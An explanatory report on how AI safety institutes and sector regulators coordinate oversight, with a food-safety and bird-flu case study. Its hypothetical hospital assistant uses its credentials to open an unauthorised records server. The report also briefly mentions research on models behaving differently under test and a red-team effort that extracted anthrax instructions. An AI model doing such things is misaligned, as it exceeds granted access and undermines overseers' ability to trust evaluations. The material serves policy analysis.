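# Coordinating AI oversight between national safety institutes and sector regulators

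## The bodies that oversee AI and what each can do

Governments oversee advanced artificial intelligence through several public bodies, most of them created at different times and for different purposes. No single body covers everything from the training of a model to the harm a faulty answer causes. Coordination between these bodies matters most when someone has to judge whether a system is safe enough, and when something has already gone wrong.

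Four kinds of body oversee AI. A national AI safety institute (some countries use "security" or another word in the name) tests advanced models and advises on their risks, but usually cannot issue orders. A sector regulator has legal powers over one field, such as medicines, banking, food or personal data, including over AI used in that field. A cyber agency helps organisations prevent, trace and recover from computer intrusions. A general AI authority enforces a law specifically about AI, whatever the field. Much of the difficulty in coordinating these bodies comes from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because one such model can be used in products in many fields and so concern many agencies.

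### A faulty model in a hospital

Suppose a hospital in England buys an AI assistant for its wards that reads patients' records, drafts discharge letters and proposes drug doses. The small software company that sells it rents access to the underlying frontier model from a large American developer. After the developer updates the model, the assistant starts proposing doses that are too high for patients with weak kidneys. It also uses the credentials it holds for unattended tasks to open a records server that nobody authorised it to use.

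Testing the model would be a job for the AI Security Institute, Britain's national safety institute. Its staff already see some models before release, including Mythos and Fable from the American company Anthropic, a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The staff could try to reproduce the dosing error, work out whether the update caused it, and tell the developer, but they could not make the developer act. The institute has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. A Bloomberg columnist, writing in Mint, described its relationships with the laboratories as voluntary. In late November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to work with the institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need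 to draw a line in the sand*.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) would be responsible for taking the assistant off the wards, provided that the assistant counts as a medical device. Software that proposes doses very likely does, but software that only drafts letters may not, so the MHRA's reach depends partly on what the maker says the product is for. British ministers point out that existing regulation applies to AI at the point of use, as one put it in an exchange in Westminster Brief. Here that is the ward, where the MHRA could stop the assistant, but the updated model could keep running in every other product that relies on it.

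The records server brings in the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which would help the hospital find out what the assistant had reached. If patients' data leaked, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, could open its own inquiry and fine an organisation that had failed to protect them. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would toughen the rules for essential services, health among them, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Whether an assistant that opens the wrong server counts as an attack at all is a question that a hospital manager would then have to settle in a hurry. Another body may soon join the inquiry. In the 2026 Budget the government put £40m into a National Agentic Security Unit, which is to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue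 AI agents, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported. (An agent is a system that carries out tasks of many steps with little human supervision.)

Nobody in Britain could fine the developer for the model as such. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes Britain as having no general AI authority and relying on its existing sector regulators. The answer would be different if the hospital were in Lyon. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that from 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office could demand documents from the developers of frontier models, request access to the models, evaluate them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Those powers concern how a developer manages systemic risk, roughly the large-scale harm that the most capable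 models could do. The authorities that oversee medical devices would still decide whether the assistant is fit for patients.

Each body in the example has information that another needs. The MHRA could withdraw the assistant without learning that an update caused the fault, and the institute could find the fault without knowing that a hospital depended on the model.

### Powers, staff and money

The table sets the body that tests models in each of four jurisdictions beside the other bodies that the hospital's trouble would involve.

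| | Testing body and role | Access to models | Legal powers over developers | Staff and budget | Others in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute: tests models before and after release, researches safeguards, advises government | Before release, by voluntary agreement | None | Over 100 technical staff; £66m a year | MHRA (product), NCSC (intrusion), Information Commissioner's Office (data) |
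| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI): assesses the safety of new models | By voluntary agreement | None | About $10m a year | Food and Drug Administration (product), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (intrusion) |
| European Union | AI Office: evaluates frontier models and enforces the AI Act against their developers | On request, with legal force | Demands for documents, evaluations, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | 36 staff in the evaluation unit | National authorities for devices, data and cyber security |
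| Australia | AI Safety Institute: monitors harms, advises on regulation | No legal right | None | A$30m | Therapeutic Goods Administration (product), Australian Signals Directorate (intrusion) |

Press figures for the funding of Britain's AI Security Institute differ widely. The institute itself gives £66m per financial year, along with priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5bn. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240m for it in the 2025 settlement, as part of £2bn for AI, which according to Highways Magazine covers 2026-27 to 2029-30. Spread evenly over those four years, £240m comes to £60m a year, close to the institute's own £66m. The Indian Express reports £360m without giving a period.

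The £360m cannot be the £240m plus the additional £120m in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The newspaper printed the £360m figure while Keir Starmer was still prime minister, and the Treasury announced the extra money in October, under his successor. The Treasury did not say how many years the £120m will cover, so it can't yet be included in an annual figure. The £66m is the safest number to use.

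Official figures for the American centre's budget differ by $1m. Congress allowed "up to $10,000,000" for fiscal year 2026, according to text quoted by Federal Budget IQ. NIST, the federal standards agency that houses the centre, uses a baseline of $11.0m and requests $28.0m for 2027. FedScoop reported that a bill to put the centre into law would provide $20m a year, and that its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100m. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press article in La Nación, put the current $10m at about one-eighth of the budget of the centre's British counterpart.

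Older documents use the centre's earlier names. It began as the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and took its present name in the autumn of 2026. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and Prabhakar and colleagues describe its sector agencies as using powers from existing law.

The European and Australian figures are weaker evidence. Stan's headcount of 36 comes from a news report and covers only one unit of the AI Office, so it is a poor guide to the size of the whole office. The Australian figure of A$30m comes from a trade magazine article, IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, which does not state what period the money covers. The article describes an advisory institute without statutory powers, which leaves enforcement to existing regulators under general laws on privacy, consumer protection and workplace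 safety.

### Evaluation, incidents and near misses

Evaluation means structured testing of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. The British institute does all three, and The Indian Express gives examples. Its researchers found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much faster at a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which usually takes a skilled human hacker 20 hours. They also study whether models recognise a test and act differently during it. To test safeguards, the institute's red team (staff who act as attackers) sent thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot until it produced instructions for making anthrax.

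None of this would have caught the kidney dosing error, which appears only when somebody runs the assistant on realistic patients. The people who know what a realistic patient looks like work in hospitals and at the device regulator, but they would struggle to tell whether the error came from the model or from the software company's own code. The cyber agency contributes its knowledge of what an intruder, or an agent with too many permissions, could reach from inside a hospital's network.

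Testing also accomplishes little unless a body with legal powers acts on the results. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained in Parliament that the institute's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. Her complaint is a little unfair to the testers, who had no power to hold back a release whatever they found.

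An incident is a harmful or unauthorised event in which an AI system played a part, and a near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The British government said in October 2026 that it would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, but the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) defines neither term.

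In the hospital example, the excessive dose is an incident if a nurse gives it and a near miss if the ward pharmacist catches it first, though a busy pharmacist may just correct the number and carry on. The opened server is an incident even if no record leaked, because nobody had authorised the access. A hospital can learn very little from one corrected dose, but the same odd error in a dozen hospitals, or in a hospital and a bank in the week after one update, suggests that the model is at fault. Only a body that receives reports from more than one sector could notice that pattern.

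Incident response covers the steps from first notice of such an event to containment, investigation and correction, and almost every step involves more than one body. The hospital would tell the MHRA about the doses and the NCSC about the server. The developer might know of the fault before either of them. (In the United States a new White House task force is to examine whether laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.)

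To contain the fault, the device regulator would want the assistant switched off at once, but investigators would want the faulty version and its logs kept unchanged. The hospital, the software company and the developer each hold part of those logs. Correction requires both a technical judgement that the repaired model no longer makes the error and a regulatory decision that the product may be used on the ward again.

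The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident with AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. It has the NCSC and the institute working on how to respond.

### What counts as coordination

Coordination here means that each body keeps its own powers but considers the others when deciding what to do and when. The MHRA might delay the assistant's full removal by an hour, while a pharmacist checks every dose, so that the institute can capture the faulty version. The institute might test the repaired model on cases that the MHRA's clinicians wrote.

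A government can instead merge the bodies, putting their powers and staff into one. The merged body then has to settle the same conflicts between its own departments. The AI Office is a partial example, since it can both evaluate a model and penalise the developer, though Prabhakar and colleagues note that enforcement of the AI Act as a whole remains divided between European and national institutions.

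Coordination requires more than exchanging information. If the AI Security Institute sends its findings to the MHRA and the MHRA only files them, the two have communicated but neither has changed what it does. Moving the institute within government is not coordination either. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the institute would move to the prime minister's and Cabinet Office, and the institute now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office. Such a move changes which minister is in charge, but does not on its own change what happens when a hospital calls the MHRA. The joint work of the NCSC and the institute on agent incidents is closer to coordination, if it ends in an agreement on who does what.

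Professional norms, agency incentives and sequencing might keep these bodies from acting together. Professional norms are the standards an agency's staff learn for judging evidence, procedure and success, and they may differ between agencies. Agency incentives are the effects that cooperating could have on an agency's budget, reputation, autonomy and exposure to blame. Sequencing is the order and timing of agencies' actions, especially when one agency waits for another.

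A simpler alternative to all three explanations is that a body may fail to act because it lacks the powers, the staff or the law. The table alone gives this explanation some support. Britain has more than a hundred technical specialists who cannot compel a developer to do anything, while the European Union has given strong powers to an office whose evaluation unit has 36 people.

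## Why agencies that share a goal fail to coordinate

Large, well-funded agencies also fail to coordinate, so shortages of staff and power cannot explain every failure. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) cites three cases in which critics blamed poor coordination between American federal agencies: the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, the response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the response to the Gulf of Mexico oil spill in 2010. In each case the agencies had much the same broad goal.

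The law professors Freeman and Rossi use the term "shared regulatory space" for a field in which several agencies hold overlapping or interlocking powers over the same activity. They prefer it to "redundancy" because two agencies in one field seldom do exactly the same job. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission come close, since both enforce American antitrust law and have to agree on who takes each case and how hard to press it. In other fields, each agency is responsible for a different part. Five federal agencies divided American financial regulation this way, and it was possible for none of them to be responsible for a risk that built up across the whole system.

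Agencies with different missions may have to cooperate on a single task. Along the American border, officials who manage public land, protect endangered species or police the border all have duties in the same area. Coordination is hardest when every agency must agree before anything can happen. A power line across federal land, for example, may need approval from several regulators and land managers, any one of which can stop it.

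The agencies in the hospital example most resemble those on the border, because testing models, regulating devices and tracing intrusions are different missions that happen to involve the same ward. If the MHRA, the NCSC and the Information Commissioner's Office had to jointly approve the faulty assistant before it could return to use, they would resemble the agencies that approve a power line, and the hospital would have to wait for the most cautious of them.

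Many agencies do cooperate. The average American law delegates powers to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, and agencies start most joint policymaking voluntarily. But writing a rule together is fairly safe, because lawyers have time to read the drafts. Sending a warning about a possible fault in a hospital is riskier, because it has to go out before the sender can be sure it is right.

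### Professional norms

Officials bring ideas of good evidence and sound procedure from their professions, and their managers may do little to change those ideas. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* that public managers gain little from better results and have to attend to the constraints that legislatures, courts and interest groups impose. They therefore have less reason than business managers to define what their subordinates do, which leaves other factors, probably including professional training, to shape the work.

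In the hospital example, a laboratory tester at the AI Security Institute would want to reproduce the dosing error before saying anything about its cause. Language models can answer the same prompt differently, so the tester would run the same patients' records many times on both the model before the update and the model after it. Someone with this training would consider one alarming dose very weak evidence, and would be embarrassed to report a finding that nobody else could reproduce.

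A product inspector at the MHRA starts with the device and needs to know which version is on the ward, what its maker says it is for, and how the error could reach a patient. An explanation of the model's inner workings would be welcome but isn't essential, because a dangerous product has to be withdrawn whether or not anybody understands the fault.

The cyber responder acts within hours and on partial evidence. If the assistant's account opens an unfamiliar server at three in the morning, the responder revokes its credentials, because a needless revocation disrupts the hospital for a day, while a missed intruder could do far more harm. Responders tend to act early but delay public statements, since an intruder could learn from them what the defenders have noticed.

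An enforcement lawyer at the Information Commissioner's Office has to identify a legal duty and the organisation that owed it, and needs evidence that will survive a challenge. The lawyer will ask who has handled the server's logs since the event, and will avoid any early remark that the hospital's lawyers could quote as proof that the office had prejudged the case.

These descriptions are somewhat exaggerated, and each habit makes sense for the work it serves. The habits cause problems when one profession depends on what another produces. Suppose the tester writes that the error "is consistent with a change introduced by the update". Another tester would read this as a fairly strong finding, but the lawyer reads it as an allegation without proof, and the inspector waits for firmer evidence. Meanwhile, the responder has rebuilt the records server and destroyed the evidence the lawyer needed.

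Weakening these norms would be a mistake. The Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, strengthened them when it moved its economists into a single Office of Economics and Analytics. Ellig, Leighton and McHenry (2022) argue that the move let the economists follow the norms of their profession more closely, and that grouping staff by expertise helps top officials hear more varied advice. The commission also gave the new office explicit authority to advise on every item with economic content.

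That authority matters as much as the grouping, because it settled in advance when the economists would have a say. It was also fairly easy to grant inside one organisation, where economists, engineers and lawyers all advise the same commissioners. But a tester at the institute and an inspector at the MHRA share no superior below ministers.

### Agency incentives

Wilson illustrated weak incentives by comparing the Registry of Motor Vehicles in Watertown, Massachusetts, with a nearby McDonald's. A restaurant manager who shortens the queue serves more customers and earns more money, but a registry manager who does the same gets no bonus and may attract drivers from the Boston office until the queue is as long as before. Agencies have a similarly weak incentive to cooperate. If the AI Security Institute spends a month helping the MHRA make a hospital product safer, the MHRA will probably get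 the credit.

The same example is evidence that agencies do not always want to grow. Wilson noticed that the Registry had shown little interest in new functions and seemed content with one service. An agency may care more about autonomy, meaning control over its own work, than about size.

Busuioc (2015), in *Friend or Foe?*, connects autonomy with reputation. She defines reputation as what an agency's audiences believe about its distinctive abilities, roles and obligations, and turf as its distinctive jurisdiction or mission. She draws on Wilson's description of agencies as seeking tasks that nobody else performs, fighting organisations that try to take over their tasks, and being wary of joint ventures. She predicts that an agency will cooperate when doing so helps its core work and leaves its unique role intact. It will resist cooperation that threatens that role, and will tend to avoid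 cooperation that has little to do with its core work.

Busuioc tested the idea on two European Union agencies: Europol, which supports national police forces, and Frontex, which supports national border authorities. She used documents, earlier studies and 21 interviews. The agencies were alike in most ways that seemed to matter. Both worked in fields that governments guard closely, and both depended on national authorities for information and staff but could not compel them to help.

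National police forces were slow to give Europol information and made little use of its joint investigation teams. They did share information with one another, but up to 80% of bilateral exchanges between liaison bureaux bypassed the formal systems, according to a House of Lords report that Busuioc cites. Police forces earn their reputation by solving cases at home, and one interviewee said that the hero is "the guy who solves the case". Another said that investigators feared Europol would find leads in too many other countries and make a simple case difficult. Europol tried to win the forces over by advertising its successes. Busuioc thinks this may have made matters worse, since every Europol success was a case that a national force had not solved alone.

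Border authorities behaved differently because they depended on each other. After the Schengen countries removed checks at their internal borders, people who entered through Greece could claim asylum in Sweden or Germany. Other countries' border authorities were therefore doing their own jobs when they helped Frontex at the Greek border. In an outside evaluation, 70% of those surveyed rated Frontex's risk analysis positively or very positively.

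The contrast is good evidence for a reputational motive, though other motives could explain parts of it. Countries may agree to host joint Frontex operations because the operations bring them money and equipment. Some police officers also worried that sharing data could expose an undercover operation, which may reflect a professional norm about protecting sources rather than a concern about turf.

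Busuioc offers a partial answer from within Frontex. Turf-protective reactions began there too after proposals that would have reversed the reputational benefits for national border authorities, even though the field and the agency had not changed.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of blame. Suppose a testing institute sees early signs of a fault in a medical product and must decide whether to warn the device regulator. There is a 0.3 probability that the fault is real. An early warning earns the institute 1 unit of credit if the fault is real and 2 units of blame if it isn't. The regulator gains 5 units from an early warning of a real fault. If the institute stays silent, both get zero.

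- The institute expects 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −1.1.
- The regulator expects 0.3 × 5 = +1.5.
- Together they expect +0.4.

The institute therefore keeps quiet, although the two agencies would be better off on balance if it spoke. Nobody in this example is lazy or hostile. The benefit goes to the regulator, while the institute alone pays for a false alarm. (AI developers face a version of the same problem when they prepare for incidents, according to Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*.)

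With these payoffs, the institute will share a warning only if the chance that it is real exceeds two-thirds, although sharing benefits the two agencies together once that chance exceeds one-quarter. The institute will hold back any warning between those levels and may keep investigating until it is two-thirds sure before sharing. Outsiders may see this delay as slow work when the institute is protecting itself against a false alarm.

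At 0.3, the institute would share the warning if the blame for a false alarm fell below about 0.43 units, if the credit for a true warning rose above about 4.7 units, or if it expected more than about 3.7 units of blame for withholding a real warning. The last change is risky because an institute that fears blame for silence may pass on everything it hears.

The example also assumes that a false alarm does the regulator no harm. If each one did it more than about 0.57 units of harm, through wasted inspections or a needless withdrawal, the joint gain would disappear and silence would be the better choice. So a withheld warning does not by itself prove that the agencies failed to coordinate. Real agencies also cannot measure blame and patient safety on one scale, though their officials still have to weigh one against the other.

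### Sequencing

Agencies that agree about the evidence and want to help each other can still respond slowly because each waits for another to finish. In another invented example, four tasks follow the first notice of a fault. Validation (confirming that the fault is real) takes 4 days. Containment takes 1 day and cannot start until validation ends. An outside evaluation takes 5 days, and a ministerial briefing takes 3.

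| Task | Length | One after another | Early start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 4 days | Days 1–4 | Days 1–4 |
| Containment | 1 day | Day 5 | Day 5 |
| Outside evaluation | 5 days | Days 6–10 | Days 1–5 |
| Ministerial briefing | 3 days | Days 11–13 | Days 1–3 |

The work takes 13 days when it is done one step after another, but only 5 days at the same pace if the evaluation and the briefing start at first notice.

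Containment finishes on day 5 under both schedules, so the early start doesn't make patients safer in this case. The eight days it saves let evaluators and ministers learn sooner what went wrong. But if the agencies in the queue had agreed to contain the fault only after the evaluation and the briefing, containment would have finished on day 13, and an early start would have taken the faulty product off the ward eight days sooner.

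If the agencies doubled the validation team and cut its work to 2 days, containment could finish on day 3. The whole response would still take 5 days under the early start, because the outside evaluation alone takes that long.

Starting early wastes work when the notice turns out to be false. Suppose a separate team handles each task, and everyone stops once validation shows that there is no fault. By then the evaluators have lost 4 days and the briefing team 3, a total of 7 team-days. If three notices in ten are real, starting early on ten notices wastes 49 team-days and speeds up three responses by 8 days each, so about two team-days are wasted for each day saved. If only one notice in twenty is real, nearly 17 team-days are wasted for each day saved.

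Mengesha observes that false alarms also erode credibility, while missed signals let harm build up unnoticed. One compromise would be to start the evaluation at once but delay the ministerial briefing until validation is complete. The response would then take 7 days, each false alarm would waste 4 team-days, and ministers would hear only about confirmed faults.

Agencies sometimes work one after another because of the law, especially where every agency has to agree before anything can happen. Norms can have the same effect if evaluators refuse to work on an unconfirmed fault, and so can incentives if no official wants to brief a minister about a problem that may soon disappear. Sequencing is a separate explanation only when the agencies could have worked at the same time and had no good reason to wait. Often nobody was responsible for checking whether the order made sense. Eugene Bardach,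 in *Getting Agencies to Work Together* (1998), treated collaboration as a matter of managerial craftsmanship, and planning a sensible order of work before an incident is a modest example of that craft.

### Simpler explanations

All three mechanisms assume that the agencies could have acted together. Before accepting any of them, one has to check whether the agencies had the legal power and enough staff to act, whether they were allowed to share what they knew, and whether politicians had deliberately kept them apart.

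The easiest reason to understand is that an agency may lack the power to act. The AI Security Institute cannot order a developer to fix a faulty model, but someone who sees only that it did not act might suspect it of being too cautious about the science.

Understaffing can look like a bad attitude. Visitors to the Watertown registry met long queues and brusque clerks, and could easily have blamed its culture. Wilson reported that the agency had lost 400 workers in 1981, about a quarter of its workforce, while its workload was rising. Similarly, an inspector who takes three weeks to answer a tester's letter may be protecting the agency's authority, or may have two hundred other letters to answer.

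Agencies cannot lawfully share some information, or can share it only under certain conditions. The hospital's logs contain patients' data, and the developer's records may contain trade secrets. Officials also cite legal bars too readily, because doing so lets them end an awkward conversation. To judge whether the law was the real obstacle, a reviewer needs to know which specific rule applied and whether anybody asked at the time for an exemption or a version with the names removed.

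Deliberate political choice is the hardest of the four to recognise, because the result can look like carelessness. Freeman and Rossi give several reasons why legislators might divide authority on purpose. Members of a congressional committee can claim credit for the agency they oversee and blame another agency when things go wrong. Dividing authority may also keep a policy out of the president's control, bring in several kinds of expertise, or make it harder for an industry to capture its regulators.

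They also use a bargaining model in which the House, the Senate and the president disagree about rules for vehicle emissions. Each wants a different balance between protecting the environment and protecting established firms, but all three would prefer certain compromises to no new rule. An environmental agency or a transport agency acting alone would choose a rule outside the range of those compromises. If both agencies have authority, they may settle on a rule between their preferences that the House, the Senate and the president can all accept. The agencies' disagreement is then part of the bargain, though the model doesn't guarantee that they will settle within the acceptable range.

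Some divisions exist to keep agencies from working too closely together. In American workplace safety, one body writes and enforces the standards and a separate commission hears employers' challenges, because an employer deserves a judge who did not write the rule. Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, treats how far to combine decisions as a permanent question. Laws that require agencies to coordinate can also have effects other than better decisions. Shah (2018) argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that they can blur lines of accountability and insulate agencies from the president.

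Freeman and Rossi think that many divisions of responsibility between agencies arise by accident, as successive legislatures add duties to those already in place. How a division arose affects what can be done about it later, because legislators who never intended the confusion may welcome an attempt to sort it out, while those who gain credit from a division have reason to defend it.

### Telling the explanations apart

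Each explanation predicts something that an investigator could look for in letters, logs, budgets and interviews.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional norms | The recipient had the information and asked for a different kind of proof | The same staff accepted similar proof from their own agency |
| Agency incentives | Officials shared privately, or only once they were sure of the credit | They shared early although they stood to lose by it |
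| Sequencing | One agency was ready and waiting for another to finish | The delay continued after the earlier task was complete |
| No legal power | Officials sought to act and the law gave them no means | The agency had used the same power in a similar case |
| Too few staff | Work fell behind everywhere, including work that involved no other agency | Only joint work fell behind |
| Legal bars on sharing | Advice from the time applied a specific prohibition | Another agency shared the same material under the same rule |
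| Political choice | Ministers or legislators considered a joint arrangement and rejected it | They asked for coordination and paid for it |

In Europol's case, national police forces exchanged information with each other outside its systems, so they had the staff and means to share it. A general ban on sharing is also hard to reconcile with these exchanges, although the rules for a private exchange about one case may differ from those for an entry in a central database. Busuioc also found that the law in some cases formally obliged national authorities to take part. Incentives and the wish to protect sources are therefore more likely explanations for their reluctance to share through Europol. Europol could not enforce the obligation, which helps explain why the reluctance could last so long.

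It is difficult to prove from interviews alone that officials are guarding turf, since few say they are. Finke (2020), in *Turf wars in government administration*, proposed an indirect test based on what departments do and applied it to policy proposals from the European Commission. If departments care about the quality of policy, they should cooperate efficiently, putting effort where it improves a proposal, whereas competition for turf should lead them to waste resources.

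It makes sense to first check whether the agencies had the powers and staff to coordinate and whether the law allowed it, because statutes and budgets can often answer these questions, while officials' motives rarely leave a clear record. But finding a gap in the law or the budget doesn't rule out motives as the cause. Officials who fear losing responsibilities to another agency may never ask for the legal power to share information, and ten years later the lack of that power will look like the reason the agencies didn't coordinate.

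## Food safety in the United States: two main regulators

American food regulators have trouble acting together, even though their legal powers go well beyond those of an AI safety institute that can only advise. They have existed for more than a century, so inexperience cannot explain the trouble. Missing powers and too few staff explain part of it, though in one case the regulator may already have had the power it seemed to lack.

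### A pizza with two regulators

The Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulates meat, poultry and processed eggs through its Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most other food, almost 80% of the national supply according to *Food Safety* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) does not regulate food, but its epidemiologists help trace outbreaks that cross state lines. Local health departments usually investigate the first cases, and states pass what they learn to the CDC voluntarily.

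Which agency regulates a pizza depends on its toppings. *The Need to Integrate Animal Agriculture in our Approach to Food Safety*, an article from the Food and Drug Law Institute, explains that FSIS regulates pepperoni pizza and the FDA regulates the other kinds. FSIS also regulates open-faced meat sandwiches, while the FDA regulates those with a second slice of bread.

The division began with two laws that Congress passed on the same day in June 1906, one on meat inspection and one on the purity of food and drugs. USDA administered both at first. Its chief chemist, Harvey Wiley, had tested the effects of adulterated food on people and campaigned for the food and drug law, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Addressing Cross-Sectoral Health Issues* (2025). The FDA left USDA in 1940 and is now part of the Department of Health and Human Services, as is the CDC. Later laws on poultry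 and egg products added to USDA's duties.

Some of the boundaries are deliberate. Oversight of catfish moved to USDA in 2014 after southern catfish farmers, who wanted tougher scrutiny of foreign competitors, won the support of Senator Thad Cochran. Cohrs Zhang, Lawrence and Florko (2024), who describe the move in *USDA, FDA turf battles hamper responses to outbreaks like H5N1 bird flu* for the health news site STAT, also cite a government watchdog's estimate that dividing seafood between the agencies wastes $14 million a year.

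### Inspectors who stay and inspectors who visit

A slaughterhouse may not operate without a USDA inspector. Inspectors examine the animals before slaughter and every carcass afterwards, and no company may sell the meat without their mark. By contrast, the FDA Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 requires FDA investigators to visit high-risk American facilities at least once every three years and other facilities at least once every five. A factory that makes cheese pizza may therefore see an FDA investigator twice in a decade, while one that makes pepperoni pizza sees a USDA inspector every working day.

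When USDA has too few meat inspectors, production stops and companies complain at once, whereas few people notice when the FDA misses a visit because it has too few investigators. According to GAO, the FDA has not met its legal targets for food inspections since fiscal year 2018. GAO has also reported staffing shortages and growing duties at the FDA over the past decade (*Overseeing Food and Drug Safety is Getting Harder at FDA*, 2026).

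The two kinds of inspector also work with different evidence. A meat inspector can see a diseased carcass and hold it back immediately. An FDA investigator sees a factory on one day and has to work out what happened on other days from records, samples and the company's written safety plan. Holding back a carcass costs the company very little, but a public warning about lettuce can ruin a season for growers who did nothing wrong, so the FDA has a reason to want firm evidence before it acts.

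FDA officials tend to think USDA responds to outbreaks more slowly than the FDA does. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, told STAT that some agricultural regulators "aren't aggressive enough early enough". A former USDA official complained that the FDA's doctors and scientists looked down on colleagues who listened to industry. USDA both regulates and promotes American farming. Jerold Mande, who has worked at both agencies, said that farmers see USDA staff as friends and an FDA visitor as a police officer. Friendly relations with farmers make it easier for an agency to get onto farms, but also mean it has more to lose by ordering them about.

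### Bird flu in dairy cattle

In February 2024, cows in northern Texas stopped making milk. Farmers and local vets looked for the cause together, and within two months researchers had identified it as H5N1, a bird flu virus that scientists have long feared could start a pandemic. USDA announced the outbreak on 25 March. By May 2025, it had confirmed infections in 1,074 herds in 17 states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Avian Influenza (Bird Flu) in the United States* (2025). The report also gives the CDC's count of 70 human cases and one death.

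The response depended on animals, milk, people and data that different organisations controlled.

| | Who controlled it | Who else needed it | Where the handover was slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle | Farmers, under USDA and state rules | Health agencies judging the risk to people | No compulsory test before interstate travel until 29 April 2024 |
| Milk | Farms and dairies; the FDA tested milk from shops | USDA, to find infected herds | No national order to test milk until December 2024 |
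| Workers | Employers controlled access to them at work | Local health departments and the CDC | Health officials needed each owner's consent to visit |
| Genetic data | USDA | Outside scientists and the CDC | A large release only on 21 April 2024 |

The order to test cattle took effect five weeks after the announcement. By then the virus had reached eight more states, according to KFF Health News' *How America Lost Control of the Bird Flu*, an investigation based on nearly 70 interviews and emails from local health departments. The order covered only lactating cows crossing state lines. Tom Vilsack, then agriculture secretary, said USDA had no authority to require tests of cows moving within a state. He did not directly answer whether the department could test cows on farms, and some food safety experts told STAT they believed it could.

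The FDA tested pasteurised milk from shops for H5N1 and found no live virus, which settled whether people could drink it. Milk tests could also have shown USDA where to look for infected herds. Researchers later reported finding viral RNA in 36% of retail samples collected between 13 April and 3 May 2024. Some of the positive samples came from five states with no reported outbreaks, according to eFeedLink's *Significant presence of H5N1 viral RNA in US retail milk* (2026). On 12 April, officials knew of only 29 infected herds nationwide. The FDA announced that month that about one in five shop samples contained traces of the virus, but USDA did not order national milk testing until December. Congress gave USDA no new powers in the meantime, so a lack of legal authority is a poor explanation for the delay.

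Before health officials could reach dairy workers, a farmer had to report a sick herd, an agricultural agency had to tell the health department, and health officials had to ask the farmer for permission to visit. According to an email that KFF Health News obtained from Weld County, Colorado, 38 dairies had active outbreaks. Officials were trying to monitor workers at 26, nine dairies had refused, and three had not responded. One farmer had pinkeye, a common symptom, but would not send his workers for tests because they were too busy. A study later found antibodies in eight dairy workers who had never been tested, 7% of the workers it covered.

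The virus's genes could have shown how it was spreading and changing. USDA released a large batch of genetic data from cattle on 21 April, nearly four weeks after announcing the outbreak. A commentary on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's website called this a data dump that further confused the public. Information sharing between the agencies seems to have improved afterwards. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) reports that CDC officials said they had used USDA's records of infected livestock to decide where to look for human cases. When they saw unusual flu activity near infected herds, they called the state or local health department to find out whether H5N1 was the cause.

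Short staffing at rural health departments also mattered. The National Center for Farmworker Health told KFF Health News that it received no CDC grant for bird flu outreach until October. USDA lost 18% of its workforce in the first half of 2025 (Henderson 2026, *USDA Lost 18 Percent of Workforce in First Six Months*), too late to explain the delays of spring 2024.

Dairy farmers also had little reason to help. They were offered compensation for lost milk in May 2024, but many feared that buyers would drop a farm on the official list. Axios' *U.S. faces mounting criticism over bird flu response* (2024) reported that new federal incentives had not significantly improved participation by mid-June. Poultry farmers have an incentive to report bird flu early because USDA pays for the birds it culls but not for those that have already died. Experts whom GAO consulted suggested extending this scheme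 to dairy farms, though the payments could strain its budget because cattle are worth much more than chickens.

### Where the claims of turf battles come from

The claim that turf battles hampered the response comes from the headline of the STAT article, published on 14 May 2024, seven weeks into the H5N1 outbreak. In the text, Cohrs Zhang and colleagues wrote only that the divided system "could hamper" the federal response. They had interviewed more than 20 former officials and independent experts, many of whom described tense turf battles between USDA and the FDA. Some gave this history as their reason for worrying about H5N1. Gottlieb and others criticised USDA for testing too few cattle, but the article describes no dispute between the two agencies over H5N1 itself.

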